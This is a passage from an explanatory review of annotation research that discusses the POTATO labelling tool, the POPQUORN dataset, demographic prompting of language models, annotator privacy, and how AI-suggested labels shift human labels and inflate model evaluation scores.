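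In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in another dataset. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits separately. A second version also had a component for each demographic group, and a third assigned people to groups at random. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100. Real groups worked no better than random ones for any characteristic tested. But the basic model had trained on other labels from the same people, so it may have learned any group differences indirectly. The experiment therefore could not show whether demographics help predict a new annotator's labels.

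Pei and Jurgens joined Orlikowski's team to test this in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets, including POPQUORN's two rating tasks. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the annotator's ID number.

When the model predicted how annotators it had seen in training would label new texts, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID did not help further. Demographics made almost no difference for annotators the model had never seen. The small gain for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, because the model could use that combination in place of an ID. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles.

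In 2023, Pei and Jurgens wrote that annotators' backgrounds play "a significant role in their judgments". Their later work with Orlikowski shows that four demographic facts poorly predict how a particular person will label a text, so a deployer who needs to know what someone thinks still has to ask them. The work doesn't rule out average differences between groups.

### Asking models to answer as a group

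Some researchers hope to replace part of this work by telling a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman in her sixties. Pei and Jurgens tested a simple form of this with Sun and Choi in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), which compared nine models' answers with POPQUORN's ratings. Without demographic instructions, the models' answers were closer to White annotators' average ratings than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Asking how offensive a Black person would find a comment brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' ratings but made no difference to GPT-4. For politeness, the same kind of instruction made both models less accurate.

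Group size complicates both the first finding and the Ruddit correlations. An average based on one rating is noisier, so a model will usually be further from it. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings, and they gave each annotator a separate baseline. The models were still about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on offensiveness, and 0.15 points further on politeness. For offensiveness, the distance grew by roughly 0.01 points for each year of the annotator's age. These effects are small, and the models had no clear "default" identity. Irrelevant details such as a house number or favourite colour sometimes changed the models' answers more than demographic details did, though not in any consistent direction.

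*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) found similar gaps in newer models. The researchers tested 23 open models on POPQUORN and on the English tweets from Pei's intimacy dataset, comparing the spread of each model's likely answers with that of each group's ratings. When given no profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. The gaps shrank when the researchers matched the number of ratings per group, but the order of the groups mostly stayed the same.

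Adding a profile moved base models, which have learned only to predict text, closer to every group, but it moved models further trained to follow instructions away from Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points above the overall average, but telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by about 0.3 points. Women's ratings were almost average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.16 points. These models appear to exaggerate some group differences and add others that are not in the annotators' ratings. More detailed profiles do not reliably fix this, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which also uses POPQUORN, finds that extra attributes can reduce agreement with people.

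### Privacy

Prolific already held some demographic information about the POPQUORN participants, but Pei and Jurgens asked for it again so that people could choose what to share and describe themselves in their own terms. They explained why they were asking and let participants select "prefer not to disclose". Over 95% of participants in the offensiveness task filled in the questionnaire. This suggests that most paid annotators will share basic facts about themselves when they know why they are being asked and can refuse. The rate might be lower for questions about religion, health or sexuality.

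Participants who consent can still be identified later. In the follow-up with Orlikowski, many people had a unique combination of only four characteristics, and POPQUORN also records occupation. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might be able to find that person's answers. The risk grows as researchers collect more details. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, includes PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot responses. PRISM records religion, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth, among other details.

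Running POTATO on a private server keeps the answers away from other companies during the study, but the deployer must still protect them before publishing the data. If Prolific IDs serve as usernames, the raw files link each participant's account to their background and opinions. The deployer should replace these IDs with random ones and consider merging rare categories, such as the oldest age groups. Merging makes people harder to identify but hides differences within the merged groups.

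## Shortcuts, highlights and AI suggestions

POTATO also has features meant to save annotators time. The 2022 release had four: keyboard shortcuts, tooltips, keyword highlights and active learning. Later versions added suggestions from language models. Some of these features also change the labels annotators choose.

### Shortcuts, tooltips and highlighted words

Keyboard shortcuts let annotators choose labels without the mouse. In the simplest set-up, 1 selects the first option, 2 the second and so on, for up to ten options. If a page has several questions, Potato can assign the number keys to the first question, the top row of letters to the second and the middle row to the third, according to its *Productivity features*.

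A tooltip is a short explanation that appears when the annotator holds the mouse over an option. For example, it might explain that "retirement" includes early retirement, so the annotator doesn't have to go back to the instructions.

Keyword highlighting marks words that may matter for the task. The deployer lists them in a file, along with the label each one suggests. This invented list is for a study of changes in people's jobs and homes:

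```csv
keyword,label,schema
retir*,retirement,work
layoff*,job loss,work
evict*,eviction,housing
```

When an annotator opens a text, the software draws a coloured box around each match. The asterisk stands for any ending, so `retir*` matches both "retired" and "retirement".

Annotators might start to read only the highlighted words, so Pei and colleagues made the software highlight some random words as well. The current default is about 5% of words, or ten in a 200-word text, which could easily outnumber the real matches. Each label has its own colour, and the random words have their own label, so a deployer should check that they look like real matches, or annotators will soon learn to ignore them.

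Random highlights discourage annotators from trusting every coloured word, but they don't help when an important word is missing from the keyword list. If the list has "layoff" and the text has "his boss let him go", the phrase stays unmarked. The current version can also hide some real matches. With `keyword_probability: 0.8` it shows about 80% of them, so annotators can't assume that unmarked text is irrelevant. The software records which highlights each person saw, which lets researchers study whether the highlights affected the labels.

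### Active learning

Active learning changes the order in which annotators see the items. Once they have labelled a few, the software trains a simple classifier on those labels, runs it on the remaining items, and moves those with the lowest-confidence predictions to the front of the queue. As more labels come in, the software retrains the classifier and sorts the queue again.

In the 2022 release, the default classifier was a logistic regression based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For a choice between "toxic" and "harmless", it calculates:

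p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of times word or pair i appears, wᵢ is its learned weight, b is a starting value and p is the estimated probability that the comment is toxic. A comment with z = 2 has a p of 0.88, which is a fairly confident prediction. A comment with z = 0.1 has a p of 0.52, which is close to even odds, so annotators see it first.

Labelling a borderline comment, one the classifier scores with low confidence, usually improves the classifier more than labelling another obvious insult. But a set made up mostly of borderline comments doesn't represent the whole collection. For example, if 5% of all comments are toxic but 30% of borderline ones are, a labelled set with 80% borderline comments and 20% randomly sampled ones will be about 25% toxic. A researcher estimating how common toxicity is must use only the random sample. POTATO lets the deployer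 choose what share of the items is sampled at random.

Potato 2.4.0 added other ways to choose items, such as picking ones that differ from each other. A language model can also choose the first items, before there are labels to train a classifier.

### The 2022 timing study

Pei and colleagues timed one annotator using POTATO, Microsoft Excel, Doccano, Label Studio and LightTag. The annotator read accounts of suicides and marked which of 22 life changes each one mentioned. Thirteen of the changes concerned work, such as retirement or a layoff, and nine concerned housing. In each tool, the annotator labelled 50 long documents, averaging 13 sentences, and 100 single-sentence ones. POTATO had shortcuts, tooltips and 118 highlighted keywords. Active learning was off, so the study did not test it.

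The annotator was about 30–50% faster in POTATO than in Excel, Label Studio or LightTag. Doccano was about as fast as POTATO for short documents and slightly slower for long ones. It had shortcuts but no highlights or AI suggestions, so shortcuts probably matter most for short documents, while highlights help to find the relevant sentence in long ones. POTATO lost much of its lead without the three aids, but Pei's team removed them all at once, so the study doesn't show how much each one helped.

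Adding the aids took just over four extra minutes of set-up. The time saved made up for this after about 20 long documents or 100 short ones, which implies these savings:

- Long documents: 240 s / 20 = 12 s each
- Short documents: 240 s / 100 = 2.4 s each

The four minutes don't include the time spent choosing the keywords and writing the tooltips. If that took an hour, the deployer would need 320 long documents or 1,600 short ones to recover the time. Newcomers, who struggled with a basic configuration in Zouhar and Kocmi's test, might need longer.

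The annotator had already labelled more than 1,000 items of each kind, so the savings may not apply to beginners. More seriously, Pei and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, although they wanted to save time without making the labels less accurate. When no label seemed to apply to a long document, the annotator read it twice if it had no highlights, but with the highlighting tool took a lack of relevant highlights as confirmation. This was faster, but an annotator working this way could miss a phrase like "his boss let him go" if it wasn't highlighted. Measuring how often this happens would require labelling the same documents with and without highlights, but Pei's team drew a different random sample for each tool.

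Pei and colleagues warn that highlights can bias the data if the keywords match some communities' vocabulary better than others'. Suppose people in one community usually write "put out" instead of "evicted". If the list contains only `evict*`, annotators who rely on the highlights will miss more of that community's evictions, and the researcher may conclude that evictions are rarer there. Tooltips can cause similar problems if their explanations leave out cases that are common in one group.

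### Suggested labels

According to Potato's *AI Support*, the current version can use a language model to give annotators hints, highlight words, explain why each label might apply or suggest an answer. One type of suggestion stars the three most likely options and fades the rest, though annotators can still choose the faded ones. On the five-point politeness scale, it would star three ratings and fade two.

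By default, these stars appear when the page loads, before the annotator has had time to form an opinion. Potato's *Option Highlighting* warns against relying on the stars too much, but also recommends them for training new annotators, who are probably the least able to spot a bad suggestion. Potato's *AI-Assisted Annotation Guide* presents AI suggestions as a way to "speed up annotation", because annotators can review and correct labels instead of starting from nothing.

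Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI-suggested labels on POTATO, with advice and development work from Pei. They used 200 passages from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five Prolific annotators labelled each passage, choosing any that applied from 20 labels. One group had no help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as coloured highlights on the options.

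The team repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 passages from conversations in Boston. The full experiment had 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, although Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in their conference abstract.

| Conversations | Suggestions | Average time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 s |
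| New York | GPT-4, plain list | 78.0 s |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 s |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted options | 66.2 s |
| New York | Llama, plain list | 91.1 s |
| Boston | None | 72.2 s |
| Boston | GPT-4, plain list | 84.4 s |

Suggestions did not save time in any version. Annotators who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the delay. But this question had only three possible answers, and it would have had to take more than 12 seconds per passage for the highlighted options to have saved time. For the plain list in New York, it would have had to take almost 24 seconds.

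The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. This table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York passages that annotators also chose:

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

### Why GPT-4's score rose

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with the majority choice of human annotators. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

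F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 passages and the human majority gives it to 16, and eight of these passages are the same. Precision is 8/20 = 0.40, recall is 8/16 = 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. A second group of people then sees GPT-4's suggestions and gives the label to 20 passages, 16 of which match GPT-4's. Precision, recall and F1 all rise to 0.80, even though only the human answers have changed.

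GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with those of people who had no help. The score rose to 0.79 when they compared the same labels with those of people who had seen GPT-4's labels. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

Some suggestions may have improved the human labels by reminding people of options they had overlooked. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators without them. Schroeder's team did not compare the labels with experts' judgments, so it is unclear which set of labels was more accurate. Either way, GPT-4's higher score is not evidence that it performed better, because every wrong suggestion that the majority accepted counted as correct.

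The changed labels could also mislead someone studying the conversations themselves. Without help, the majority found four of the 200 passages in which people based their vaccination decisions on data. With GPT-4's list, this rose to 19, and a motive that had seemed rare tied for the second most common in its group. Krippendorff's alpha would not reveal this problem, because when several annotators see the same suggestion and accept it, their agreement rises whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

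The annotators were crowdworkers, and specialists might reject more suggestions. Both models are also long out of date. Newer ones may agree with unassisted annotators more often, in which case suggestions would have fewer labels to change. Testing a model on labels it helped produce would still be circular.

### Solo Mode

Potato 2.3.0 introduced Solo Mode, in which one person and a language model share a task that would normally need a team. According to Potato's *Solo Mode*, the work proceeds roughly as follows:

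1. The person describes the task. A model writes a prompt, the instructions for labelling, and the person edits it.
2. The model invents difficult examples. The person labels them, and the software uses these labels to improve the prompt.
3. The person and the model label real items in parallel. The person decides the cases on which they disagree, and the prompt improves further.
4. When their labels match often enough, the model labels the remaining items alone.
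5. The person checks a sample of the model's labels. If the sample fails, the person returns to labelling.

By default, 40% of the items chosen for the person to label are ones the model is unsure about, 30% are chosen for variety, 20% are random, and 10% come from earlier disagreements. This mix is harder than the collection as a whole, so the model may look worse than it is.

The model takes over labeling when its labels match the person's on 90% of at least 50 items. Fifty items is a small sample, so if 45 labels match, the true agreement rate for similar items could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A model with a true rate of 80% has about a 5% chance of passing the first check, and it has further chances because the software checks again after every human label.

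The rule is much looser for rating scales. By default, ratings that differ by one point count as agreement, according to Potato's *Solo Mode Advanced Features*. A model that rated every email 3 out of 5 would count as agreeing with every human rating of 2, 3 or 4. This useless model could take over the labelling if no more than 10% of the human ratings were 1 or 5. A deployer who uses ratings should require exact matches, or at least compare the model's agreement rate with that of a constant answer.

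Solo Mode also learns from only one person. This may be enough when the labels have clear definitions, but POPQUORN's annotators often disagreed about offensiveness and politeness, and such disagreement can be valid. On tasks like these, even a model that matched the annotator perfectly would have learned only one person's standards.

Jurgens and colleagues present the workflow as "efficient dataset creation without a large annotation team". Their abstract gives no figures for the time it saves or the accuracy of the labels. Schroeder and colleagues' results don't apply directly, because their annotators did not improve a prompt or hand work over to a model. But Solo Mode carries a similar risk if the person sees the model's answers while labelling. Someone who accepts doubtful answers will raise the agreement rate, so the model may take over too early.

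### Keeping human labels independent

The simplest safeguard is to have people label some items without seeing the model's answers, which Potato can do in several ways. In one workflow, described in Potato's *AI-Assisted In-Context Learning (ICL) Labeling*, people check 20% of the model's labels by default, mixed in with their ordinary items. The deployer can choose these items at random or favour those the model was unsure about, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

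Potato's *Judge Calibration* describes a stricter test for models that label data. Each model answers every question several times, and its most common answer becomes its label. Its confidence is the share of runs that gave that answer, so four out of five is 80%. People then label a sample without seeing the models' answers. The final report includes accuracy, F1 and alpha. It also compares confidence with accuracy, since labels with 80% confidence should match the human answer about 80% of the time. In the example configuration only one person labels the sample, but several are better for a subjective task.

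A blind sample tests the model more fairly, but it doesn't correct the other labels, which suggestions may have influenced. The researcher also needs to know how much seeing the model's answers changes people's own. Solo Mode's "blind suggestions" option measures this and makes the handover depend on how often the person and the model agree before the person sees the model's answer.

For ordinary tasks, a deployer can include ready-made suggestions in the data file for a random half of the items. If a label is much more common in that half, the suggestions have probably influenced the annotators. This comparison could have revealed the jump from four passages to 19.

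Telling annotators that suggestions come from AI seems to have little effect on how often they accept them. The share of GPT-4's labels that the majority of annotators accepted stayed between 81% and 87% in all three formats, with or without the disclosure. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing the model's confidence or alternative answers instead, but did not test either. Potato can already star several options and give reasons for each label, so a researcher could use it to run that experiment.

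Using one model for suggestions and testing another only partly avoids inflated scores. GPT-4's labels agreed more with Llama's (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of unassisted people. Human labels that had moved towards GPT-4's would therefore probably raise Llama's score too.

People can also revise the model's instructions instead of reviewing its labels one by one. In *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling text according to experts' definitions, users inspect and revise the prompts and keep a record of each version. Solo Mode has a similar prompt history. With this approach, annotators see fewer of the model's suggestions, but researchers still need labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers to test whether the new instructions work.
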